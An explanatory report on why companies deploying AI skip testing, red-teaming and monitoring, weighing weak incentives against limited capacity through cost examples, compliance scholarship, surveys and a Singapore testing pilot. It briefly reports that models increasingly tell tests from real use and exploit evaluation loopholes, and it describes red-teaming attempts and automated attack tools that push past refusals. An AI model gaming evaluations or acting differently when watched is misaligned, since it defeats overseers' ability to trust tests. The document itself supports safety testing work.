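# Why companies that deploy AI skip safety practices: weak incentives and limited capacity

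## Deployers, safety practices and the two explanations

A deployer is an organisation that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work or product, usually one built on another organisation's model. A bank that screens loan applications with AI is a deployer, and so is a shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers on its website. The organisation that built the model or system is the developer. Most people encounter AI through deployers. Miriam Vogel, head of the organisation EqualAI, made this point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, naming banks, social media platforms and news organisations as places where the public encounters AI.

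How safely such a system behaves depends partly on the developer and partly on work only the deployer can do: testing the system on its own cases, trying to break it, and watching it in use. Many deployers skip this work even though good tools for it are free. One explanation is an incentive barrier, where the organisation could do the work but would gain less from it than it would spend. The other is a capacity barrier, where the organisation would gain from the work but lacks the staff, skill, data or access to do it at a cost it can bear. Anyone who wants deployers to behave differently has to know which barrier is present, because a fine does little when nobody at the firm can run a test, and training does little if the firm has capable staff but has decided not to do the work.

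### What the practices involve in a small firm

Suppose a firm of 40 people sells heaters and cookers online. It employs two software engineers and nobody whose job is AI. A chatbot on its website answers questions about deliveries, returns and warranties, and can look up customers' orders. The firm rents the chatbot from a software vendor, which built it on a language model from a large AI company.

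Evaluation is a structured test of how a system performs on a set of cases, before or after release. In this firm, someone would collect a few hundred questions of the kind customers ask, write down the right answers from the returns policy and product manuals, run the questions through the chatbot and count the errors. This is a local evaluation because it uses cases from the firm's own business rather than relying on the developer's results. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, to find its failures before others do. An employee might spend a day or two posing as a hostile customer, trying to get the chatbot to reveal a stranger's address from the order records, promise a free cooker or explain how to bypass a gas cut-off valve. Monitoring means measuring how the system behaves in real use. Someone would read a sample of conversations each week, log the wrong answers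 and check for a sharp rise in errors after the vendor changes something.

This work can be done without a research laboratory, but someone has to spend time on it and judge matters that software cannot settle, such as whether a vague answer about a warranty counts as an error.

A model developer is far better placed to do such work. Its engineers can inspect the model's internals, retrain it and compare versions. The heater firm can test the chatbot only by sending it text and reading the replies. If it finds a fault, it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, cut off its access to the order records, complain to the vendor or switch vendors. The developer can also spread the cost of a good test over millions of users, while the heater firm's few hundred test questions benefit only that firm. The firm also depends on several suppliers (the vendor, the model developer and the company that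 hosts the order database), any of which may change a component without warning and make last month's test results out of date.

Relying on the developer's tests solves only part of this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. No developer has tested its model against the heater firm's returns policy either. The deployer knows more about these details than anyone above it in the chain, because it has the policy, the manuals and the complaints. A developer can build in limits on what an AI system may access, but only the heater firm knows which records its chatbot should open.

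If a firm's chatbot leaks an address or gives wrong advice about a gas valve, the person harmed is usually a customer. The firm itself suffers only to the extent that it faces legal or contractual liability or damage to its reputation.

### When testing pays

These facts fit into a single comparison. A firm that weighs costs against benefits will take up a safety practice when

> (cut in the probability of harm × size of the harm × share of the harm the firm bears) + commercial gain > tool price + staff cost

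with every term reckoned over the same period, say a year.

The part in brackets is the reduction in the firm's own expected loss. Commercial gain covers anything else the firm earns by testing, such as a contract with a buyer that insists on seeing results, or extra sales from a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, makes the general point that investors, employees and customers can give a business reasons to act on public problems apart from any legal requirement. Staff cost covers the time staff spend learning and doing the work, and the fees of any outsider who does it for them. A lack of capacity therefore appears in the comparison as a high staff cost.

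A free tool sets the tool price to zero and leaves the other five terms unchanged. Good design may also save some staff hours, but it would do so in a paid tool too.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious incident, such as a leak of customer records that fraudsters then use, and testing cuts the chance to 1%. An incident would cause $500,000 of harm, so testing is worth 1% of that, or $5,000 a year, to the firm and its customers together. The testing tool is free, and testing brings no commercial gain. The firm bears either 20% of the harm or all of it. Testing costs $2,000 a year if an engineer on the staff already knows how to do it, and $8,000 if the firm has to train someone or hire a consultant.

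| Firm | Expected saving to the firm | Staff cost | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to firm and customers together | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff, bears 20% of harm | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 | +$3,000 | No |
| Skilled staff, bears all harm | $5,000 | $2,000 | +$3,000 | +$3,000 | Yes |
| No skilled staff, bears 20% of harm | $1,000 | $8,000 | −$7,000 | −$3,000 | No |
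| No skilled staff, bears all harm | $5,000 | $8,000 | −$3,000 | −$3,000 | No |

Only the skilled firm that bears all the harm tests. Training wouldn't lead the skilled firm that bears a fifth of the harm to test, because it already has the skill. It would start testing if its share rose above 40%, because its saving would then exceed $2,000. The unskilled firm that bears a fifth needs both the skill and a larger share of the harm. Full responsibility alone would leave it $3,000 short, and skilled staff alone would leave it $1,000 short.

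Now suppose the tool had cost $4,000. None of the four firms would have tested, because even the best placed of them would have spent $6,000 to save $5,000. Making the tool free would lead only that firm to test. Free tools can therefore matter, but mainly to organisations for which testing was already almost worth the cost.

The column for firm and customers together shows that an unskilled firm makes the efficient choice by skipping testing while it costs $8,000, since testing would avert only $5,000 of expected harm. A regulator could force the firm to test with penalties worth more than 1.6 times the harm, but the testing would still cost more than it saves. Making testing cheaper would be better. If an advisory service could cut the firm's cost from $8,000 to $2,000, the service would be worth running at up to $3,000 per firm per year, provided the firm bore enough of the harm to use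 it. The clear failure among the four cases is the skilled firm that bears a fifth of the harm. It passes up $3,000 of benefit a year because most of that benefit would go to its customers.

Making firms responsible for harm can still reduce it where testing isn't worth the cost, because firms can take other precautions. Suppose that letting the chatbot look up orders saves the heater firm $3,000 a year in staff time, and that disconnecting it from the order records would remove the whole 2% risk. The expected harm from that risk is $10,000 a year. If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, it expects to pay $2,000 a year and keeps the connection, but if it bears the full $10,000, it disconnects the chatbot, which takes no expertise.

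A company's size also affects whether it tests, because harm tends to grow with the number of customers, while the cost of writing test cases grows much more slowly. A company with $5 million at stake instead of $500,000 would save $10,000 a year by testing, even if it bore only a fifth of the harm. It would therefore pay the $8,000 that testing costs without skilled staff. On these figures, small deployers would probably skip testing more often than large ones under the same law and with the same skills.

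### Where the two explanations run together

Managers naturally say "We lack the expertise," and in the $8,000 rows this is true, but firms often buy expertise they lack. The heater firm employs no tax lawyer and still files its taxes, because the penalty for not filing is larger than the fee. If a consultant will test the chatbot for $8,000, a manager who cites a lack of expertise is in effect saying that the test isn't worth $8,000 to the firm. That may be because the price is high or because customers bear most of the loss. A manager can therefore truthfully cite a lack of expertise even when the underlying barrier is weak incentives.

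Firms cannot always buy the testing they need, though. One firm can outbid its neighbours for a scarce tester, but all the firms in a market cannot do so at once. If a thousand firms want testing and the available testers can serve two hundred, a law that makes all thousand liable will first raise the testers' fees, and will add testers only as fast as people can train. The specialists who test the most advanced models already face similar constraints. Some of them told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. They often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, and the computing bill for large tests is becoming prohibitive. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributed much of this to companies granting access voluntarily, so that testers "have to stay on their good side", which money does not straightforwardly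 buy. Checking a chatbot against a returns policy is far less demanding than probing a frontier model, but the heater firm still cannot buy access to the inner workings of its vendor's system if the vendor will not sell it.

An organisation faces an information barrier when it does not know of the risk or the practice, or misjudges the size of either. Suppose the skilled firm that bears all the harm believes its yearly risk is 0.2% and that testing would halve it. It decides not to spend $2,000 of staff time on testing because it expects to save only $500, although the true saving is $5,000. From outside, this looks like the result of a weak incentive, but the direct remedy is a credible estimate of the risk. Some would class the barrier as a lack of capacity, since knowledge is a resource, but it also depends on incentives, because a firm that would pay for only a fifth of an incident has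 less reason to find out how likely one is.

### Three tests of which barrier binds

The binding constraint is the barrier that, if removed on its own, would change what the organisation does. Asking managers is not a reliable way to identify it, for the reason just given. Changing one thing and watching what they do is more informative, and there are three ways to do this.

One way to test the two explanations is to lower the cost of testing without changing the firm's incentives, for instance by sending each firm a skilled tester at no charge. If firms that used to skip testing now do it, limited capacity was stopping them. If they ignore the offer, something else was. Another way is to keep the cost the same and strengthen the incentive, either by making the firm pay for more of the harm or by having a large customer demand test results. Firms that then start testing were held back by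 weak incentives. A third way is to make both changes and compare the outcome with what each achieves separately. If firms test only when both changes are made, as with the unskilled firm that bears a fifth of the harm, both limited capacity and weak incentives were stopping them.

However, enough of either remedy will get any firm to adopt a safety practice. In the worked example, help that pushed the cost below $1,000 would persuade the skilled firm that bears a fifth of the harm, even though its problem is weak incentives. A big enough penalty would persuade even a firm with no skills. The result of a test can therefore be interpreted only relative to the size of the change, and the useful comparison is between remedies that somebody might realistically pay for or enact.

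Real policies are also harder to interpret. A new law tends to bring guidance and new consultancies, which change the cost of compliance as well as the stakes. Firms that accept free help have volunteered for it, and may have been more willing to adopt safety practices from the start. Higher stakes can also produce paper compliance, where a firm meets the form of a requirement without doing the work behind it. For example, a firm that faces a fine for having no test report can satisfy the inspector by acquiring one. Errors found and fixed are therefore better evidence that a firm has changed its practices than the number of certificates it holds.

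### The same dispute over firms and treaties

Scholars of regulation debated this distinction long before companies deployed chatbots. Robert Kagan and John Scholz set out an influential version in a 1984 chapter, drawing on interviews with inspectors at American agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, and with managers at foundries, refineries, nursing homes and trucking firms. They gave three explanations for why businesses break rules: a business may calculate that breaking the rule pays, disagree with the rule on principle, or be too badly organised to follow it. Deterrence suits the first kind of business, negotiation the second and education the third. Kagan and Scholz warned that an agency that relies on only one explanation does damage wherever the cause is different.

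Some evidence from Kagan and Scholz's interviews is hard to explain by weak incentives or limited capacity alone. Enforcement officials described three large refineries in one part of California whose violation rates differed sharply, even though inspectors visited each of them virtually every day. Corporate safety managers found that supervisors and foremen cooperated more readily once told that the law required a measure. The legal duty gave the company a stronger incentive to comply and also gave its skilled staff more influence. Kagan and Scholz did not claim that their sample was representative, so these observations suggest possibilities but do not settle the question.

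In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, Pearce and Tombs (1990) attacked the thesis that corporate illegality calls for a different kind of regulation from other law-breaking. Supporters of that thesis saw corporations as "political citizens" who sometimes err rather than as "amoral calculators". A regulator who shares this view will advise and persuade, but a calculating firm has no reason to follow the advice.

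The sharpest exchange concerned treaties between states. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom break treaties out of calculation. They more often blamed ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. They also pointed out that deliberation uses up resources: "Decisions are not a free good." Officials save their attention for what is urgent and otherwise follow routine. This habit favours compliance when a state has signed a treaty, but a 40-person firm with no testing routine is likely to carry on without testing.

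Chayes and Chayes's main example of limited capacity is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It required members to report how much of these chemicals they consumed each year. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully. A group of experts found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, which mostly could not collect the data without technical help. Chayes and Chayes contrast such duties with the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which any state, however poor, can obey by not testing. To cut sulphur emissions, a government has to write rules, measure pollution and police power stations and drivers, which takes scientists and money. Evaluating a chatbot is much more like cutting emissions than obeying the test ban.

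Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed the conclusion Chayes and Chayes drew from this. States choose which treaties to sign, and they may comply easily because they sign treaties that require little of them. The paper gives the example of a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that has not reduced its support for music, finds about the same number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, so she needs to know how difficult the music was. The equivalent for a treaty is its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

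Downs and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small model in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. A deeper cut raises the gain from cheating faster than it raises the benefit of the agreement. Each country keeps to the agreement only because the other threatens to raise its own tariffs for a time if it cheats. With the figures they chose, a threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. On this account, the good record of lightly enforced treaties is weak evidence of how states would treat demanding ones.

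They also responded to the argument that states break rules because they lack the capacity to comply. Compliance with the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions was poor for years. Monitoring catches is expensive, but many of the worst offenders were developed states that could have managed it had they thought it in their interest. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others went on fishing. The same problem arises when a company says it lacks the expertise for a safety practice.

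Their best case concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 the regime changed course and required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Authorities could now bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator some $20,000. Cheaper compliance cannot explain the improvement, because complying now cost owners more. But the new rule was also easier to check. Inspectors can look for a tank in port far more easily than they can catch a discharge on the open sea, and once a shipyard has installed the tank, compliance depends much less on what the crew does each day. A requirement that is simple to verify and hard to fake may have mattered as much as the penalty.

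A later statistical analysis tested the capacity account on the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution, and found no positive effect of a state's political capacity on compliance. The treaty's wording was also clear and its members had adequate time to meet their obligations, so the evidence counts against the Chayes and Chayes explanations for this treaty. The result does not apply to the Montreal reporting problem, where the states that struggled were developing countries without the means to collect the data.

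Deployers differ from states because courts can compel a firm to pay, and firms don't negotiate the laws that bind them in quite the way states negotiate treaties. But the argument about depth still applies to them. If most firms report that they evaluate their AI systems, that means little unless we know what they count as an evaluation. Typing ten questions into a system would qualify under many definitions, and would take very little time or money.

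### The two positions on AI today

Both explanations have current advocates. The incentive view had wide support at a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. In a joint statement, more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They were writing about developers, who have more skill and money than any other organisations in the field. If skilled developers leave known methods unused, a shortage of skill cannot be the only reason companies skip safety practices, though it may still be the main reason for a firm that sells heaters. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, most initiatives for managing AI risk were voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn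 some practices into law.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems against attack, states the capacity view most clearly. It argues that even where fixes exist, problems of distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay or prevent their adoption. It cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 37% of organisations reported having a process to evaluate the security of AI. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked what the field should do, and they put a shared resource hub first for cost-effectiveness. The hub would be a free, curated collection of tools and guidance, with notes on what each is good for and when it was last reviewed. A short "Start here" section would serve software developers who build with AI but don't want to become security experts. One person or a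 small team could start the hub.

That ranking supports the capacity view less strongly than it seems to. The experts rated the hub as good value for a small outlay, which could be true even if it changed the conduct of rather few firms. In a separate ranking by importance, they did not place it in the top ten. In the worked example, a hub would save the heater firm the hours it would have spent looking for a tool and learning the basics, but the firm would still have to write test cases from its own returns policy and judge the answers. The hub also would not change the share of harm that falls on customers. Several of the paper's authors disclose a financial interest in its subject. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and evaluation, and one co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools. That interest bears more directly on the paper's calls for red-teaming specifications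 and auditing protocols than on a free library.

In the same paper, Gekker and colleagues also make an incentive argument, but about companies protecting the most advanced models from hostile states. They argue that market forces will not produce enough security in this case, because each further layer costs the company much more while the benefit spreads across society. In terms of the adoption condition, the company bears a small share of the harm and faces a high cost. They therefore recommend public money and, where necessary, mandates for frontier laboratories, and a well-kept library for everyone else. Recommending only a library assumes that ordinary deployers already have enough reason to test and lack only the means. If so, the library should bring in firms like the heater seller without any change in who pays for a leak. Otherwise, such firms will have little reason to open it.

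## What companies report doing, and what they say stops them

Several organisations have asked deployers why they skip safety work, but their surveys contain more about what companies have written down than about what they do. None of the large cross-sector surveys described here measures what share of deployers test a system on their own cases, try to break it, or check its answers once customers are using it. The World Economic Forum figure that Gekker and colleagues cite is about the closest, and it covers only security. Surveys of hospitals come closer because they cover tests of particular models, but hospitals are unusual deployers.

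Most company surveys ask about "responsible AI", a loose term for the policies, staff and checks meant to keep AI systems safe, fair and lawful. A company can have many such policies and staff without ever testing its AI systems.

### What companies disclose

The largest study, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), used the public reports, web pages and policies of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model read them and filled in a questionnaire for each company, answering only where the text explicitly stated the answer. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The selection favoured companies with high market values and many employees.

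| What the company publicly reports | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| An AI impact assessment of any kind | 28% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls against bias | 9% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Fewer companies report the practices that are closer to daily work. Of the companies with controls against bias, 2% named a third-party audit, or about five companies in the whole sample.

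In an impact assessment, a company works out whom a system might harm and how, which may or may not involve testing. The most common kind concerned data protection, reported by 18% of companies, while 7% reported a human rights assessment and 5% an ethical one. European law requires a data protection assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, so many companies have a legal duty to carry one out. That duty appears to have worked as an incentive, but the same law also brought in some of the skill needed, because it made many companies appoint data protection officers. Companies with staff or resources for AI governance named that officer more often than any other.

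These figures count what companies disclose, so a company that tests its chatbot every week and publishes nothing looks the same as one that has never tested it. Even Thomson Reuters, on its own website, summarised the study as showing that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the study found that 72% do not report any. The figures can also overstate what companies do, since a company can publish a policy that nobody follows.

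### What companies say when asked

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of about 500 organisations, carried out between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in these areas. McKinsey ran the survey with the AI Index, a yearly review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), whose *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the fuller results. The survey has no responses from China. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it gains if companies conclude that they need help.

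Eleven percent of respondents said their organisation had no responsible AI policies, down from 24% a year earlier. Inaccurate output was the more widely addressed of two risks: 74% considered it relevant to them and 71% said they were actively mitigating it. For AI systems taking unintended actions, the figures were 44% and 29%.

The 71% is hard to reconcile with how little companies disclose, unless "mitigating" includes even minor measures. A weekly check of the chatbot's answers would count, and small print warning customers that the answers may be wrong might too. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem of depth about treaties. Respondents rated their own organisations more modestly, with an average of 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place.

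About 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share as the year before. If that figure is right, many managers have never seen a failure that would justify the cost of testing. But the figure may be low partly because firms that don't monitor their systems miss many of their failures.

LangChain, a company that sells software for tracing and testing AI agents, found in its own report on agent engineering that tracing was far more common than evaluation. Once an engineer switches tracing on, software automatically records each step an agent takes, though this only amounts to monitoring if someone reads the records. Evaluation requires someone to decide what the right answer would have been. People who respond to a toolmaker's survey are more likely than most to use such tools, so both practices are probably rarer among deployers in general. The gap is consistent with a lack of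 skill, because evaluation demands more of it, but also with weak incentives, because firms that saw little benefit in either practice would drop the more laborious one first.

### Large and small companies

Larger companies report almost every practice more often. In the disclosure study, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion had an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Among the largest companies, 16.4% had independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the smallest. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute the difference to budgets, staff time and in-house expertise, and recommend templates, shared assessment tools and affordable advice for smaller firms.

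That is a reasonable guess, but large companies also differ from small ones in other ways. They have more customers to harm, which can be reason enough to test, and more investors and regulators watch them. Location also complicates the comparison, because half the small companies were in Asia and 45% of the large ones were in North America. The "small" companies may also be worth more than a billion dollars, and the study includes none comparable to a 40-person firm that sells heaters.

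In the McKinsey survey, 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in yearly revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. The largest companies are not necessarily spending a greater share of their revenue, since $25 million is less than 0.1% of $30 billion. But a share that pays for a specialist team at a company that size would not pay for one tester at a small firm.

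### The obstacles companies name

McKinsey also asked about the main obstacles to putting responsible AI measures in place, and separately about the obstacles to using AI agents at full scale. The shares add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several answers.

| Obstacle | To responsible AI, earlier survey | To responsible AI, latest survey | To scaling AI agents, latest survey |
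|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and training gaps | 51% | 59% | – |
| Resource or budget constraints | 45% | 48% | 34% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| Unclear or insufficient business value | – | – | 32% |
| Security and risk concerns | – | – | 62% |

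These findings appear to strongly support the capacity view. Respondents cite lack of knowledge most often, and the share citing it is rising, while few blame their executives. The rise may partly reflect a change in respondents, since McKinsey's earlier survey wave covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*.

A larger problem is that the survey's published list of obstacles to responsible AI has no option for "this is not worth the money". The list for AI agents does have such an option, and about a third of respondents chose it. A manager who thought that testing cost more than it saved would have had to choose "budget constraints" or "organisational resistance", or write in another answer, which almost nobody did. The survey could therefore hardly have identified weak incentives as a separate obstacle.

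The answers about agents also suggest that companies have a stake in safety. Security and risk concerns were holding back 62% of respondents, who presumably expect to suffer if an agent goes wrong. A company can respond to risk by using less AI, whether or not it knows how to test it, as the heater firm does when it disconnects its chatbot from the order records.

### What 161 studies of practitioners found

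Academic researchers have spent longer with the people who do this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only nine included anyone from Asia. The participants were data scientists, engineers, designers, product managers and others in industry. Many worked at companies that build AI, so the review is better evidence about developers than about firms that pay to use someone else's chatbot.

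More than 120 of the 161 papers found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well, and more than 120 found that companies gave the work low priority compared with building and releasing products. At least 81 papers must therefore have reported both problems. The two explanations occur together in the same companies, and counting papers is not enough to choose between them.

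Some of the evidence on skill comes from researchers watching practitioners make mistakes with free tools, rather than from what practitioners say about themselves. In one study, data scientists overtrusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by a model. In another, participants tried to remove sex bias by deleting the column that recorded sex, which often fails because other columns contain the same information. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked results that made the model look fair. These people had the tools and were willing to spend time on them, so their lack of skill was a real obstacle.

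Other studies describe practitioners who could have tested more deeply for bias but ran only superficial tests because product teams set the timetable and budget. Some met resistance from managers when their work would cost money or delay a launch. More training would have done little to help people in this position. In an early study, companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for harmful bias.

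A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination law already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, and the testing stayed improvised. They may have been unable to find qualified people, or the law may have been enforced too weakly to make them hire any.

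Safety practices were harder for start-ups than for large technology companies. In a 2021 study, practitioners at small businesses and start-ups recognised that they should check their models for bias. Their main obstacle was the pressure to survive, which left them little capacity to do so. Lack of awareness had been a more widespread problem a few years earlier, when many practitioners had never heard of the free fairness toolkits from Microsoft, IBM and Google. Studies since 2023 find that many more people use these toolkits, though often still without understanding the results.

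Deng and colleagues also collected arguments that practitioners and researchers think would win more support from managers. One is that the work can be made easier, for instance with tools that explain their own measures and fit into existing routines. The others appeal to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and existing or expected regulation. In the adoption condition, the first lowers staff cost, and the rest raise either commercial gain or what a company loses by doing nothing. Customer demand is especially relevant here because a developer's customers include deployers. In two of the studies, work on explaining model outputs gained support once customers asked for it. A large buyer can evidently influence its supplier this way, but a 40-person firm probably cannot.

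These accounts describe what persuades managers, but the studies seldom measured the quality of the resulting work. Several warned that companies motivated by profit or publicity tend to do the visible safety work and leave the harm unaddressed. However, rewards inside a company seem able to sustain duller work. Documentation used to depend on volunteers, but some companies now count it towards staff performance targets, and people there keep doing it even though it is laborious.

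### Barriers to monitoring

The American standards agency NIST has published the fullest list of reasons why organisations do not monitor AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The first two workshops brought together 33 federal experts and 26 from outside government to discuss questions including "What are the critical barriers to post-deployment monitoring of AI systems?" The third had 157 attendees, of whom about 42 described themselves as deployers or distributors and about 84 as academic researchers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme. The resulting list covers problems that informed people raised, but it does not show how many deployers face each one.

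The authors list incentives and resources separately. Under incentives, one attendee said that developers and deployers have few requirements or other reasons to worry about harm to people. Another pointed out that nobody will build monitoring features unless customers are willing to pay for them. Attendees also saw little reason for companies to report incidents. Under resources, the authors list the cost of computing, the wages of people who check outputs, and the difficulty of hiring experts or training existing staff. One attendee warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", in which case its lack of skill would also create an information barrier.

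The two headings overlap. Rao and colleagues list administrative burden under incentives and give the example of a field study that waits months for internal approval, but in the adoption condition that delay is a staff cost like any other. Another comment in the resources section combines the two explanations: either monitoring has to become cheap enough to be practical, or companies have to become willing to pay more for it.

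Some barriers would remain even if a company were motivated and well staffed. Attendees complained that they could not see what outside vendors did with their data, and that vendors released new features faster than anyone could work out how to monitor them. There are also few agreed standards for what to measure.

### Why stated reasons cannot settle the question

Companies explaining their own failings are likely to emphasise capacity rather than incentives. They can say "We need more training" without criticising anyone, and it may help them get a budget. Telling a researcher "Our customers would bear most of the loss" is embarrassing, and putting it in writing is risky if a customer might later sue. McKinsey's respondents also worked on AI governance, risk or investment, and many of them would be among the first to benefit from more training and staff, so a finance director might have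 listed different obstacles.

Even an honest answer does not show whether the cause is weak incentives or limited capacity. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI teams are often badly understaffed and that senior leaders direct hiring towards product development. These companies had money for engineers and chose to put them elsewhere. When a large technology company says it lacks staff, the shortage often reflects its priorities. The heater firm has only two engineers, so its shortage is much more likely to be a real limit on what it can do.

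Each problem can also cause the other. Managers who see little value in testing won't pay for training, so their staff stay unskilled. Unskilled staff produce superficial tests that find little, which gives managers a reason to think testing has little value. A survey taken at any point in this cycle would record both complaints but would not show whether training or heavier penalties would be the better way to break it.

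Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments. The rest can show that a barrier exists, and sometimes how people experience it, but not what the company would have done without it. To find that out, researchers have run experiments on factories and website owners.

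## Singapore's testing pilot: the work a free tool leaves undone

In 2025 a pilot backed by Singapore's government paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with firms that specialise in testing such systems, to supply the testing skill that many deployers say they lack. The pilot had no comparison group, but its records show in some detail which testing tasks software can do and which fall to the deployer.

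### What the free tools do

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations that a programmer defines with a set of questions and a rule for marking the replies. It sends the questions to the system, applies the rule and logs every exchange. NVIDIA's garak sends a model a stock of known attacks and flags replies that look like failures. Microsoft's PyRIT automates more elaborate attacks, including long conversations in which one language model repeatedly changes its prompts to get past another's refusals. Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, offers both red-teaming and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a marking scheme. All four are open source, so anyone may download and adapt them, though users may still have to pay for the AI models used in a test.

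The ready-made material works best for risks that all chatbots share. The foundation's parent is a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks of applications built on large language models (LLMs) and lists benchmarks for undesirable content, hostile prompts and inaccuracy. Moonshot already had a benchmark for content that is harmful or illegal by Western standards. The kit's benchmarks for inaccuracy are only planned, and cover Singapore's law and general facts about Singapore and South-East Asia. The kit lists none for data leaks or biased decisions, because the right test depends on which records an application can open and what the organisation considers fair. A firm that sells heaters would worry mostly about wrong answers and leaked addresses, so it would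 have to write most of its own test.

Good published scores for the underlying model don't remove the need for this. Singapore AISI warns in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* that a model with strong scores may still fail once it is part of a system with its own data, filters and longer conversations.

### Testing the heater firm's chatbot

Suppose one of the heater firm's two engineers downloads Inspect in the morning and has it working by the afternoon. She still has no test questions to put into it.

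| Step | What software can do | What the firm has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what counts as a failure | List common risks | Judgement about its customers, policies and legal duties |
| Collect realistic cases | Reword and multiply questions, add known attacks | Real questions and permission to use them |
| Establish correct answers | Draft answers from documents | Someone who knows the policy and can fill its gaps |
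| Grade the replies | Mark every reply with a model | People to mark a sample and correct the grader |
| Set a threshold | Count the failures | A decision on how many are acceptable |
| Act on failures | Rerun the failed cases after a fix | Authority to change the chatbot or press the vendor |
| Repeat after a change | Run the saved test again | News of the change and up-to-date answers |

Once she reads some replies, she finds it harder than she expected to decide which ones are failures. If the chatbot promises a refund the firm doesn't owe, it has failed. Declining to discuss a gas valve may be right, but if the chatbot also declines to say when a cooker will arrive, customers will stop using it.

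The firm's old emails are the best source of realistic questions, but they contain names and addresses, so she has to remove these and check that the firm is allowed to use the messages. A language model can then turn each question into misspelt, angry or devious versions within minutes. To test for leaks safely, she needs made-up customers in the order records, and she may need the vendor's help to add them.

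Writing the correct answers takes longer. Most are in the returns policy, but the policy may not mention a heater that came free with a cooker, and then a manager has to decide what the firm owes the customer. The University of Groningen's *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers* describes an automatic checker for chatbot answers at the support desk of AFAS, a Dutch software company. Researchers who worked on the checker found that whether its decisions are accurate and useful also ultimately depends on knowledge specific to the organisation.

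With 300 questions, she could mark the replies herself in a day or two, but she won't want to do that every month. A second language model can mark them instead, but even a fairly good grader can give a misleading error rate. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of the 300 wrong, and the grader correctly judges 95% of the right replies and 95% of the wrong ones. It will flag nine or ten of the real errors, but also 14 or 15 of the 290 good replies. The error rate will appear to be 8% when it is about 3%, and most of the flagged replies will be fine. To find this out, she has to mark a sample herself and compare the results. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025), which reports on a test of an insurer's chatbot, described model graders as viable but "unreliable without additional safeguards".

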